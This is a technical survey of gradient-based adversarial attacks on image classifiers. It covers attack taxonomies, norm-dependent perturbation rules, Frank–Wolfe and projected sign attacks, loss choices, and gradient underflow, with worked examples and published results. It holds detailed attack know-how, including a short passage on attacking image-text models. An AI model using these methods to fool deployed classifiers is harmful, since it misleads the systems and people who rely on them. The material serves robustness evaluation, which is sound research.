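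*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) instead divides the loop into two broad groups of operations. Operations on the gradient form the attack's "surface", and operations on the input, such as a random restart, form its "traveler". These groups do not match the original two steps. For example, a saliency map belongs to the surface because it transforms derivatives, while Papernot and colleagues counted it as perturbation selection.

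### Eleven attacks in the same slots

The table below describes attacks by what they differentiate, how they choose a change, how they respect the constraints, how far they move and when they stop. DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack, DDN (decoupling direction and norm) and the Brendel–Bethge attack are minimum-norm attacks. Projected gradient descent and Auto-PGD use a fixed budget, here in l∞. T is the number of passes.

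| Attack | Quantity differentiated | Selection rule | Constraint handling | Step rule | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | loss for one label | signs | one step as long as the budget | ε | one pass |
| Iterative sign method | loss for one label | signs | steps add up to the budget | ε/T | T passes |
| Projected gradient descent (random start) | loss for one label | signs | projection | constant | T passes |
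| Feature attack in advertorch | difference between internal features | signs | projection | constant | T passes |
| Auto-PGD | loss for one label | signs, with momentum | projection | halves when progress stalls | T passes |
| Jacobian saliency map attack | logit of every class | highest-scoring pair | cap on changed pixels | constant θ | target label or cap |
| DeepFool | logit gaps between classes | shortest move to the nearest estimated boundary | no budget | length follows from the gap | first change of label |
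| Carlini–Wagner (l2) | size of δ plus weighted margin loss | Adam | penalty on size, change of variables for pixel limits | set by Adam | pass limit for each of several weights |
| DDN | loss for one label | gradient divided by its length | rescaling to a budget that shrinks after success | cosine decay | T passes |
| Brendel–Bethge (start from a misclassified image) | logit gap near the boundary | move that most reduces the distance to the original | search along the boundary | limited step length | T passes |
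| Random search | nothing | random change, kept if the loss improves | candidates from within the budget | size of the candidate change | success or query limit |

Several of the first five rows are closely related, and *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) presents three of them as variants of one update. The iterative sign method takes T steps of length ε/T, so it cannot exceed the perturbation budget, and with T = 1 it becomes the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent allows longer steps, so it needs a projection to stay within the budget, and it also adds a random start.

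Projected gradient descent and advertorch's feature attack differ only in the quantity they differentiate. Changing that quantity alone can make an attack much stronger. In *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked models that process images together with text. They kept projected gradient descent but replaced the loss with one that pushes the model's representation of an image away from the correct label or description. When the task was to judge whether a text fits an image, the new loss reduced the ALBEF model's accuracy from 79.91% to 5.66%, while an earlier image-only attack reduced it to 42.72%. The advantage was much smaller when the task was to answer questions about images, where accuracy was 48.70% with the new loss and 52.78% with the earlier attack. According to *The Power of Decaying Steps*, later attacks on such models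 still rely on projected gradient descent.

However, the number of slots in which two attacks differ depends on the scheme. Auto-PGD adds momentum and a variable step to projected gradient descent. AttackBench assigns these changes to two slots, the optimiser and the schedule, while a scheme with a single slot for the update would show only one difference. The table helps identify what changed between two attacks, but the number of differing cells does not measure how similar they are.

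### Attacks that fit only loosely

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that is already misclassified, whereas most attacks start from a correctly classified image and use the gradient to change its label. It moves along the boundary between classes towards the original image, using the gradient to find the boundary's direction so that the image stays misclassified. Pintor and colleagues include the attack in their framework by allowing line 1 to start from the target class and by writing the problem as minimising the perturbation's size while the loss stays below a limit. Line 5 still describes descent on the loss, although the attack mainly reduces the distance to the original image.

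AttackBench similarly includes more than optimisers in its optimiser category. Some sparse attacks run another complete gradient attack inside each pass and give its result to a linear solver. Cinà and colleagues record this as "gradient descent plus linear solver", so one entry covers a whole attack with its own loss, steps and stopping rule.

Random search is harder to include because it reverses the two original steps, picking a change before measuring its effect. Evolution strategies are easier to include. They try many random changes and average them with weights that depend on the loss. This average estimates a gradient, so computing it can count as sensitivity estimation. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* links evolution strategies to another gradient-free method, consensus-based optimization, which moves a set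 of candidate images towards a weighted average of their positions.

The scheme of Assion and colleagues covers all of these, including those that use evolution or random sampling, because its description of an attack as "an optimisation problem and a method" fits almost any search. The algorithm of Pintor and colleagues is specific enough to exclude some attacks, so readers can also use it to find the line where an attack went wrong.

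### Have the frameworks produced new attacks?

Later frameworks divide the loop in two ways, one of which is to enumerate combinations of its components. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* varies the loss, the saliency map, the random restart and other components independently, and most of the resulting attacks were new. Researchers still have to run the attacks to find out which combinations are worth using.

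The other is to derive a missing part from the rest of the scheme, as Demontis and colleagues did for poisoning. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, describes work that treats many attacks as gradient descent with different rules for adapting the updates. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) takes this approach to sign-based attacks, relating them to AdaGrad, an optimiser for training neural networks that divides each component of the gradient by a measure of its size over all passes so far. If the measure includes only the current pass, AdaGrad divides each component by its own absolute value, leaving only the sign. Other measures give new attacks, such as one that gives recent gradients more weight and sums absolute values instead of squares. These attacks move components by unequal amounts, so they need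 a projection even where the iterative sign method does not.

*Frame the adversary* (2026) changes the permitted set and derives the selection rule from it. The attack measures a perturbation by its coefficients in a frame, a collection of patterns that can represent any image exactly and may contain more patterns than the image has pixels. The paper calculates which direction raises the loss fastest under this measure and uses that direction in ordinary projected gradient ascent. Here the framework produces a new rule as well as classifying known attacks.

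The paper reports higher scores for this attack than for AutoAttack, a standard group of attacks that perturb pixels directly. But the comparison depends on how the budgets correspond, because a frame perturbation of size ε can have a pixel norm of up to ε times a constant that depends on the frame. Equal budgets may therefore allow changes of different sizes to the image.

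## How does the distance measure determine the perturbation?

The derivation of the selection rule in *Frame the adversary* also gives the rules of older attacks, including the sign step. Once the attacker fixes a norm and a budget, a short calculation gives the best change under the linear approximation of the loss.

### One linear problem

Near the current image, the loss is approximately L(x, y) + g·δ, where g is the input gradient. The first term does not depend on δ, so the untargeted attacker has to solve

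maximise g·δ over δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

A targeted attacker solves the same problem with g replaced by the negative gradient of L(x, t). Hölder's inequality limits how large the inner product can be:

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm with exponent q is the dual of the norm with exponent p. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l1 and l∞ are each other's. No permitted perturbation can therefore raise the linear approximation by more than ε‖g‖_q. A perturbation reaches this limit if it uses the whole budget, each component has the same sign as its derivative, and |δᵢ| is proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, derive the resulting formula, which for an attacker who maximises the loss reads

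δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)) / (Σⱼ |gⱼ|^(p/(p−1)))^(1/p)

For p = 2, the exponent in the numerator is 1, and the perturbation is the gradient rescaled to length ε. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0, so the sizes of the derivatives stop mattering and only their signs remain. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the component with the largest derivative takes the whole budget. With g = (3, −4, 1) and ε = 0.1, the results are:

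| Norm of the budget | Selection rule | Perturbation | Predicted gain | Dual norm of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | signs | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | 8 (l1) |
| l3 | general formula | (0.072, −0.083, 0.041) | 0.59 | 5.86 (l1.5) |
| l2 | gradient divided by its length | (0.059, −0.078, 0.020) | 0.51 | 5.10 (l2) |
| l1 | largest component only | (0, −0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 4 (l∞) |

Each gain is 0.1 times the dual norm. The toy classifier's limit is 9ε by the same rule, because 9 is the l1 norm of the weights (2, 1, −3, −3) in the gap between classes 1 and 4.

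Under an l∞ budget, the sign step exactly solves a linear approximation of the attacker's problem, but it may not solve the problem itself. In 2018, Chen and colleagues attacked Inception V3, an undefended ImageNet classifier, with random target labels and ε = 0.05. A single sign step produced the target label for 1.2% of 250 images, while every iterative attack they tried succeeded on all 250 within the same budget.

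A similar argument works when the number of changed components is capped and each may move by at most θ. The best perturbation moves the components with the largest derivatives in absolute value by θ each. With a cap of two and θ = 0.1, the perturbation in the example is (0.1, −0.1, 0) and the gain is 0.7. The Jacobian saliency map attack has such a cap but does not solve this problem, because its score multiplies two sensitivities instead of adding up gains.

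Limits on pixel values complicate the solution. These limits and an l∞ budget together form a box, so clipping each component of the sign step still gives the exact maximiser. Under an l1 budget, the selected component may already be at its upper or lower limit, in which case clipping cancels the entire step and the attacker has to select another component.

### Equal radii are not equal changes

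The gains of 0.8, 0.51 and 0.4 do not show that l∞ attacks are the most efficient, because a radius of 0.1 allows very different changes in the three norms. The sign perturbation in the example has an l2 length of 0.173 and an l1 length of 0.3. A fairer comparison rescales all three directions to size 0.1 in one norm at a time:

| Norm in which the size is 0.1 | Gain from signs | Gain from the gradient's direction | Gain from the largest component |
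|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.800 | 0.650 | 0.400 |
| l2 | 0.462 | 0.510 | 0.400 |
| l1 | 0.267 | 0.325 | 0.400 |

Each rule is best only in its own norm. The middle row shows why Papernot and colleagues were wrong about sign steps and Euclidean distance. To match the gain of the l2 step, a sign step must be √d ‖g‖₂ / ‖g‖₁ times as long, where d is the number of components. This factor is 1 only if all derivatives have the same size, and it approaches √d if one derivative dominates. For a given gain, the sign step minimises the largest change to any single component.

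The differences between norms grow with the size of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components, so an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows an l2 length of 1.74 and an l1 length of 96. Attacks use nearly all of this allowance. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, measured an average l2 length of 1.73 for the fast gradient sign method at that budget. An l1 budget of 8/255 allows a total change of eight brightness levels across the whole image.

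### Step and project, or move part of the way

An iterative attack can use the linear solution in two ways. Projected gradient descent takes a step in the best direction and then repairs any violation of the budget:

δ_new = P(δ + αu)

Here u is the maximiser for radius 1, α is the step size, and P is the projection. For l∞, P clips the perturbation. For l2, P shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. For l1, P has no closed formula and requires a specialised procedure.

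The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly misleading. Chen and colleagues point out that the attack moves along the signs of the gradient, which makes it steepest descent with respect to the l∞ norm, whereas the standard method in optimisation moves along the gradient itself. They explain that using the signs helps because the gradient near the original image is often so small that the standard method needs a large step size to move at all. Such steps soon carry the perturbation out of the permitted set, and projection then keeps it from moving much further.

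The alternative is the Frank–Wolfe method, which Marguerite Straus-Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. It computes the maximiser v over the whole permitted set, with radius ε, and moves part of the way towards it:

δ_new = (1 − γ)δ + γv, with γ between 0 and 1

This update always stays within the budget without projection, because a weighted average of two points in a convex set is also in the set. Bomze, Rinaldi and Zeffiro (2021) review the method in *Frank-Wolfe and friends*. They include adversarial attacks among its applications and note that solving the linear problem often takes less computation than projecting.

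Under an l∞ budget, the Frank–Wolfe update equals δ + γε sign(g) − γδ. The last term pulls the perturbation towards zero, and so the image towards the original. If the gradient in the example stayed at (3, −4, 1) and γ were 0.5, every component would differ from its original value by 0.05 after one pass, 0.075 after two and 0.0875 after three, without ever reaching the limit of 0.1. A projected attack with sign steps of 0.05 would reach that limit on the second pass and stay there.

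The perturbation is a weighted average of the maximisers, so it also takes its structure from them. For example, an l1 attack that starts from the original image changes at most one new component per pass, so ten passes change at most ten components.

### What the convergence rate guarantees

Chen and colleagues measure the progress of their attack by the Frank–Wolfe gap, the gain that the linear approximation still offers from the current point:

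gap(δ) = ε‖g‖_q − g·δ

At the original image in the example, with an l∞ budget, the gap is the full 0.8. It is zero exactly at stationary points, where the linear approximation offers no further improvement within the budget. They prove that the smallest gap found in T passes is at most

√(2CKD²(f₀ − f*) / T), with C = (3 − β) / (1 − β)

Here f is the loss a targeted attacker minimises, f₀ is its value at the original image, and f* is its lowest value in the permitted set. K limits how fast the gradient can change, D is the Euclidean diameter of the set, and β is the weight momentum gives to earlier gradients. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many passes.

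The proof assumes that the permitted set is bounded, which holds for any norm budget, and that a finite K exists. Chen and colleagues concede that the second assumption fails for deep networks in general, but defend it by citing evidence that batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values, makes the loss smoother. The proof also requires a constant step γ calculated from K and f*, which an attacker on a real network does not know.

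Even where the assumptions hold, the bound can be loose. The diameter of an l∞ ball is 2ε√d, so the bound gets worse as images get larger, while an l1 ball has a diameter of 2ε at any image size. Momentum also weakens the bound, since setting β to 0.9 raises C from 3 to 21, although Chen and colleagues report that momentum speeds up their attack in practice. Most importantly, the model may still return the correct label at a stationary point, so a gap of zero does not mean the attack has succeeded.

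### Frank–Wolfe attacks in practice

In their 2018 experiments, Chen and colleagues compared the targeted attacks on two undefended models, with l∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for ImageNet. They tuned each attack's settings by grid search.

| Attack | Success, MNIST / ImageNet | Average passes, MNIST / ImageNet | Average distortion, MNIST / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 21.5% / 1.2% | 1 / 1 | 0.300 / 0.050 |
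| Projected gradient descent | 100% / 100% | 6.2 / 8.7 | 0.277 / 0.049 |
| Iterative sign method with momentum | 100% / 100% | 4.0 / 5.0 | 0.279 / 0.049 |
| Frank–Wolfe with momentum | 100% / 100% | 3.3 / 4.8 | 0.256 / 0.019 |

On ImageNet, the Frank–Wolfe perturbations were less than half as large as the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of projection, because projection tends to leave perturbations at the edge of the permitted set. The step length probably also contributed, because a projected attack with short steps can succeed before it reaches the edge, and a Frank–Wolfe attack with γ = 1 reaches the edge in its first iteration.

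Seven years later, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tested the approach under l1 budgets, where projection is hardest. They attacked a logistic regression on MNIST, and a ResNet-56 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Besides the basic method they tried one version with momentum and one with "away steps", which can reduce the weight of a poor earlier choice. The results for ResNet-56 at their largest budget, 64/255, were:

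| Attack | Passes | Accuracy after attack | Time per image (ms) | Components changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 94.37% | – | – |
| Fast gradient sign method (l∞ budget) | 1 | 20.90% | 154 | 3,071.9 |
| Projected gradient descent | 10 | 94.19% | 1,305 | 2,956.8 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 10 | 92.08% | 12.8 | 2.8 |
| Frank–Wolfe with momentum | 10 | 92.13% | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| Frank–Wolfe with away steps | 10 | 92.10% | 3,895 | 2.8 |

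The first attack in the table, the sign method, is not comparable with the rest. Korotkova and Katrutsa included it as a familiar reference, but its budget of 64/255 applies to each component separately, so it is allowed a total change 3,072 times as large as the l1 attacks are.

Among the l1 attacks, the Frank–Wolfe versions were stronger than projected gradient descent, but none was strong. The best lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, and projected gradient descent lowered it by 0.2. Results were similar for logistic regression at an l1 budget of 0.5, where three passes of the Frank–Wolfe attack lowered accuracy from 92.68% to 87.21% and three passes of projected gradient descent lowered it to 92.63%. The more elaborate versions were not clearly better on either model.

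The missing projection probably doesn't explain the advantage. After one pass, the projected attack on ResNet-56 had changed about 2,937 of the 3,072 components, which suggests that it did not use the single-component step that is optimal for l1. Spreading an l1 budget over many components reduces the gain, as the table of rescaled directions shows. A projected attack that used the single-component step would be a better test.

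The runtimes are also hard to interpret. One pass of the sign method took 154 milliseconds per image and one pass of Frank–Wolfe took 1.27, although both need one backward pass and neither needs an l1 projection. Projection therefore cannot explain this 120-fold difference, and the implementations must have differed in some other way. The time for the away-steps version is not directly comparable with the others, because Korotkova and Katrutsa ran it on one image at a time. Frank–Wolfe lost most of its speed advantage on the vision transformer, where ten passes took 4.04 seconds with projection, 4.79 with basic Frank–Wolfe and 3.89 with momentum.

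The vision transformer results contain what looks like a copying error. The row for ten Frank–Wolfe passes has exactly the same figures as the one for ResNet-56, with accuracies of 94.0%, 93.62%, 93.09% and 92.08% at the four budgets and an average of 2.78 changed components. Five passes of the same attack left the transformer's accuracy at 97.21% at the largest budget, compared with 97.28% without an attack, so a fall to 92.08% after five more passes would be surprising. Korotkova and Katrutsa's conclusion that the basic method is clearly strongest on the transformer depends on this row. In the other rows, no l1 attack lowered the transformer's accuracy by more than 0.07 percentage points.

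### Sets other than lp balls

The derivation works for any set over which the attacker can maximise a linear function, so it does not require an lp norm. Different sets lead to visibly different perturbations.

*Frame the adversary* limits a quadratic expression, δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where the matrix M makes some patterns of change more expensive than others. The maximiser is

δ = εM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

If M is the identity matrix I, this is the l2 rule. If M instead gives changes to the second component of the example four times the weight, the perturbation becomes (0.080, −0.027, 0.027), with a predicted gain of 0.37. The first component now changes the most, although the second still has the largest derivative. In the paper, M comes from a frame of localised wave patterns, so one step changes many pixels in a coordinated way. The projection multiplies the perturbation by (I + 2λM)⁻¹, and a bisection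 search finds the λ that brings the perturbation back to the edge of the set.

The permitted set is now an ellipsoid, which makes it harder to choose a comparable budget. The paper gives the ellipsoid the same volume as the l∞ ball of the attacks used for comparison, but sets of equal volume can allow changes that are not equally visible. For a plain Euclidean ball in 150,528 dimensions, the paper's formula gives a radius of about 188ε, so the ball contains perturbations that change a single component by about 188 times the l∞ limit. With budgets matched in this way, the paper's adversarial examples fooled undefended ImageNet models other than the one attacked in 74.5% of cases on average, compared with 33.6% for AutoAttack. Some of that difference may come from the shape of the set rather than a better search.

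Kazemi and colleagues limit the trace norm of the perturbation, treated as a matrix of pixels. Any matrix is a weighted sum of patterns, each the product of one column and one row. The weights are the matrix's singular values, and the trace norm is their sum. The best perturbation uses only the pattern with the largest weight in the gradient matrix, just as the l1 rule changes only the pixel with the largest gradient component. If the gradient matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), its singular values are 4 and 2. With radius 0.1, the best perturbation adds 0.05 to all four pixels and gains 0.4, while changing one pixel by 0.1 would gain only 0.3.

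Here the Frank–Wolfe method clearly requires less computation, because it needs only the leading pattern while the projection needs all of them. On an undefended ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, 20 Frank–Wolfe passes with a radius of 1 reduced accuracy from 93.94% to 2.77%, while projected gradient descent on a trace-norm ball reduced it to 24.22%. Large perturbations of this kind look like blur, which a viewer might not recognise as an attack.

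Kazemi and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 trained to resist l∞ attacks. With a radius of 1, the trace-norm attack reduced the network's accuracy to 44.28%, compared with 49.95% for projected gradient descent at an l∞ budget of 8/255. The trace-norm perturbations also had a smaller average l2 length (1.38 against 1.68). With a radius of 3, the trace-norm attack reduced accuracy to 3.06%, but the average length rose to 3.37.

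The Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness moves and how far, so a slight shift of an object counts as a small change even if many pixel values differ. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) optimises a table whose entries give the amount of brightness moved from one pixel to another. Moving a unit from pixel i to pixel j changes the linear approximation by gⱼ − gᵢ and adds the distance between the two pixels to the total distance moved, so the best transfers have the highest gain per unit of distance.

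Suppose the three components of the example are neighbouring pixels in a row, each with brightness 0.5, and the attacker's total transport is limited to 0.1. Moving brightness from the second pixel to the first gains 3 − (−4) = 7 per unit, more than any other transfer for the same distance. The perturbation is therefore (0.1, −0.1, 0), which gains 0.7 and leaves the total brightness unchanged.

For a real image, Wu and colleagues penalise distance and adjust the penalty by bisection until the transfers fit the budget. A tiny numerical error in the exact maximiser can redirect all of a pixel's brightness, so they smooth the choice of destination slightly. They also developed an exact projection for the same set. The linear step ran two to three times faster than the projection, and the two attacks were almost equally strong. On a CIFAR-10 network, with a budget equivalent to moving 0.5% of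 the brightness by one pixel, projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 3.4% and Frank–Wolfe to 3.7%.

An earlier attack with an approximate projection had left the same network's accuracy at 65.6%. Wu and colleagues traced the difference to the projection by testing it on two random vectors 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should have returned a point at distance 0.5, but the approximation returned points at distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on its settings. With a radius of 1, the point was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the approximation still pulled it inwards. In an attack, this error undoes much of each step, so the perturbation hardly grows if the steps are short. The network had seemed fairly robust because the attack handled the constraint incorrectly, even though its gradients were correct.

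## How do repeated updates reach a chosen label?

An image moving toward a chosen label can pass through regions that the model assigns to other classes, where the direction computed at the start may no longer help. The usual attack therefore repeats short sign steps, computing a new gradient for each.

### The projected sign update

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this loop as the basic iterative method. Starting from x' = x, the version for a target label t repeats

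x' ← P(x' − α sign(∇ₓL(x', t)))

This is the targeted sign step of the one-pass method, which moves each pixel by α, but with the gradient taken at the current image x' instead of the original.

P is the projection. For an l∞ budget and pixel values between 0 and 1, it sets each component to

min(1, xᵢ + ε, max(0, xᵢ − ε, x'ᵢ))

Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per pass. For a budget of ε levels, they set the number of passes to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 passes when ε is 16. With that budget, a pixel whose derivative keeps its sign reaches its limit after 16 passes, and the projection holds it there for the other four.

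According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Mądry and colleagues pointed out that the basic iterative method is the l∞ version of projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a library of attacks and defences, accordingly implements it as projected gradient descent without the random start. Kurakin and colleagues defined the basic method as untargeted and called the version aimed at the least likely class the iterative least-likely class method, but *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* describes the original method as aimed at that class.

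### A worked example with three classes

An invented classifier with two inputs is small enough to follow the attack pass by pass. Its logits are:

A = 2 − x₁

B = 1 + 3x₁ − x₂

C = x₁ + 1.5x₂

The attack starts at (0, 0), where the classifier outputs A, and aims for C with sign steps of 0.25. It minimises the margin loss, max(A, B) − C. The budget is 1 and the inputs may take any value, so the projection changes nothing.

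| Point | A | B | C | Label | Margin loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A | 2 | (−2, −1.5) |
| Pass 1: (0.25, 0.25) | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.625 | A | 1.125 | (−2, −1.5) |
| Pass 2: (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 | 1.25 | B | 0.75 | (2, −2.5) |
| Pass 3: (0.25, 0.75) | 1.75 | 1 | 1.375 | A | 0.375 | (−2, −1.5) |
| Pass 4: (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | C | −0.5 | – |
| One step of size 1: (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | B | 0.5 | – |

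Raising both inputs helps the target as long as A is the strongest rival. But raising x₁ also raises B, three times as fast as it raises C, and after two passes B replaces A as the strongest rival. The first component of the gradient then changes sign, so the third pass lowers x₁ but still raises x₂.

A single step of size 1 in the first direction does not account for this change. The linear approximation at the start predicts a margin loss of −1.5 at (1, 1), which would be a clear success, but the true value is 0.5 and the classifier outputs B. A step in that direction would have to be longer than 2 to reach C, although an l∞ perturbation just over 0.75 is enough if the two inputs move by different amounts.

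With a budget of 0.9, the projection would pull x₂ back from 1 to 0.9 on the last pass. The logits there are 1.5, 1.6 and 1.85, so the attack would still reach C.

An untargeted attack on the same path would have stopped at (0.5, 0.5), where the label is B. If it had followed its own gradient, it would have reached B in a single step, at (0.25, −0.25). That step is the quickest way out of A, but it lowers the logit of the target, C.

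After the third pass, the classifier outputs A again. An untargeted attack that ran for three passes and returned only its last point would count as a failure, even though an earlier point had been misclassified. Pintor and colleagues found in 2021 that the projected gradient descent code in four widely used Python libraries returned only the last point.

### What to differentiate

Cross-entropy and the margin loss use the rival classes differently. With zᵢ for the logits and pᵢ for the softmax probabilities, the gradient of the cross-entropy for target t is

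∇ₓL(x, t) = Σᵢ≠ₜ pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − zₜ)

The cross-entropy gradient weights the gradient of each rival's lead over the target by that rival's probability. The margin loss uses only the strongest rival, with weight 1. At the start of the example, the cross-entropy gradient is 0.665 × (−2, −1.5) + 0.245 × (2, −2.5) = (−0.84, −1.61). Its signs match those of the margin loss's gradient, and cross-entropy takes the same four steps to C. The two losses can give different steps when several weaker rivals together outweigh the strongest one.

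*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) found that the two losses did about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly better on some. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found the margin loss the most reliable on average, but it did worse than cross-entropy on some models. Attacks that switched between cross-entropy and the margin loss during a run lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 percentage points more than the corresponding single-loss attacks.

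*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) proposed a third loss, the difference-of-logits ratio. If z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on are the logits from largest to smallest, the attacker maximises

untargeted: −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

targeted: −(z_y − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

For the logits 2, 1 and 0 with correct label A, the untargeted ratio is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by ten or adding a constant to all of them changes neither the ratio nor the predicted label. The denominator also favours points where the second-largest logit approaches the largest while the third stays well below them.

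The targeted version needs a different denominator. If the target ranked third, the untargeted denominator would equal z_y − zₜ, so the ratio would be constant at −1 and its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this, but requires at least four classes.

The targeted ratio also compares the target only with the correct label. At (1, 1) in the example, the target C is 1.5 ahead of the correct label A, but the classifier outputs B. This loss is therefore better suited to an evaluator who counts any wrong label as a success than to an attacker who needs a specific one.

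### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

For an untargeted attack, the weights in the cross-entropy gradient are the probabilities of the wrong classes, which are all tiny when the model is very confident in the correct class. A sign step ignores the gradient's size, so this would not matter in exact arithmetic, but with limited numerical precision the gradient can round to zero.

Yu, Xu and colleagues analysed the resulting errors in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025). The softmax calculation subtracts the largest logit from all the others, so a class whose logit is λ below the largest contributes e^(−λ). By their calculation, this term becomes zero when λ exceeds about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit. If every wrong class trails by more than that, the gradient is exactly zero and the update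 does not change the input.

Multiplying the example's logits by 110 produces this failure. The classifier labels every point as before, but at the start B's logit is 110 below A's and C's is 220 below A's. In 32-bit arithmetic, the untargeted cross-entropy gradient there is zero, while the margin loss still gives the correct sign step.

Rounding causes problems earlier. Yu and colleagues bound the error in a 32-bit calculation by 2⁻²³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. If the leading class is ahead by a logit gap of 16, the other classes' total probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Assuming the gradient of the logit gap has size 1, the rounding error can then be about as large as the part of the gradient that the attack needs.

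In a targeted attack, high confidence shrinks the gradient at the end rather than the start. The correct label begins with a probability close to 1, so the gradient gives nearly full weight to its lead over the target. The weights approach zero only as the target's probability approaches 1, and by then the attack has succeeded.

An earlier loss, MIFPE (for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), divides all logits by the gap between the two largest before applying the softmax. In the example, this cancels the factor of 110. Yu and colleagues' version, T-MIFPE, also multiplies the logits by a factor t, which it recalculates on every pass to limit the relative error. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 in an untargeted attack, the best t is about 1.15, which raises the coefficient of the important gradient term only from 0.335 to 0.338.

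They tested the losses in untargeted attacks of 100 passes on models defended with methods from 2021 or earlier. The table gives robust accuracy for four of them, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. AutoAttack used at least 4,900 passes.

| Defence and data | Cross-entropy | Margin | Logit ratio | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
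| Uncovering limits (WRN-70-16), CIFAR-10 | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Robustness library, ImageNet | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.06% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

Cross-entropy made the first model look almost twice as robust as it was, and switching to the margin loss removed nearly all of that error. Recalculating t on every pass made little difference: compared with MIFPE, it lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 percentage points on any model and raised it slightly on both ImageNet models. On the third model, AutoAttack brought robust accuracy more than seven points lower than any single loss did, so a better loss does not always make up for a limited search.

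### A higher loss without a wrong label

Precision cannot explain every failure. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, compare two perturbed versions of an image whose correct label is 4:

| | Probability of label 4 | Probability of label 6 | Cross-entropy | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | 4 |
| Version 2 | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | 6 |

The first version has the higher loss, but only the second fools the model. In the first, the two largest logits differ by 0.40, far too small a gap for rounding to matter. The problem is the objective, because cross-entropy depends only on the correct label's probability, while the prediction depends on whether any other label has a higher probability. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 (2.30) guarantees a wrong label and a loss below ln 2 (0.69) guarantees the right one, but a loss between these values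 can occur with either.

This suggests another explanation for some of MIFPE's gains. Dividing by a gap of 0.40 multiplies the logits by 2.5, which shifts weight towards the highest-scoring rival class. On models with such small gaps, the method may work because it changes the objective rather than because it reduces rounding errors.

Liu and colleagues instead maximise p_r − p_y, where r is the most probable wrong label. They argue that an attack on this difference tends to get trapped in local optima, so their method, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), splits the task into stages. The first stage lowers p_y. Later stages also push down one of the other probabilities so that the strongest wrong label can gain. In the third stage, for example, as long as the attack has not succeeded, it maximises essentially

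(p_r − p_y) / (p_r − p₍₃₎)

where p₍₃₎ is the third-largest probability. The numerator is negative, so the ratio rises if the strongest wrong label catches up or if the third-largest probability falls. After a success, the denominator changes form so that the attack keeps pushing in the same directions.

All stages use projected sign steps, and each starts where the previous one ended. A run of 500 passes has four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps per stage. The table shows untargeted success rates on a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10, with an l∞ budget of 8/255. VAT is standard adversarial training, and the other three defences are later variants.

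| Attack | VAT | MART | HAT | LOAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 56.55% | 48.47% | 46.91% | 45.10% | 49.26% |
| Auto-PGD | 57.28% | 49.37% | 47.66% | 45.96% | 50.07% |
| Carlini–Wagner, limited to the budget | 56.28% | 53.70% | 50.63% | 49.28% | 52.47% |
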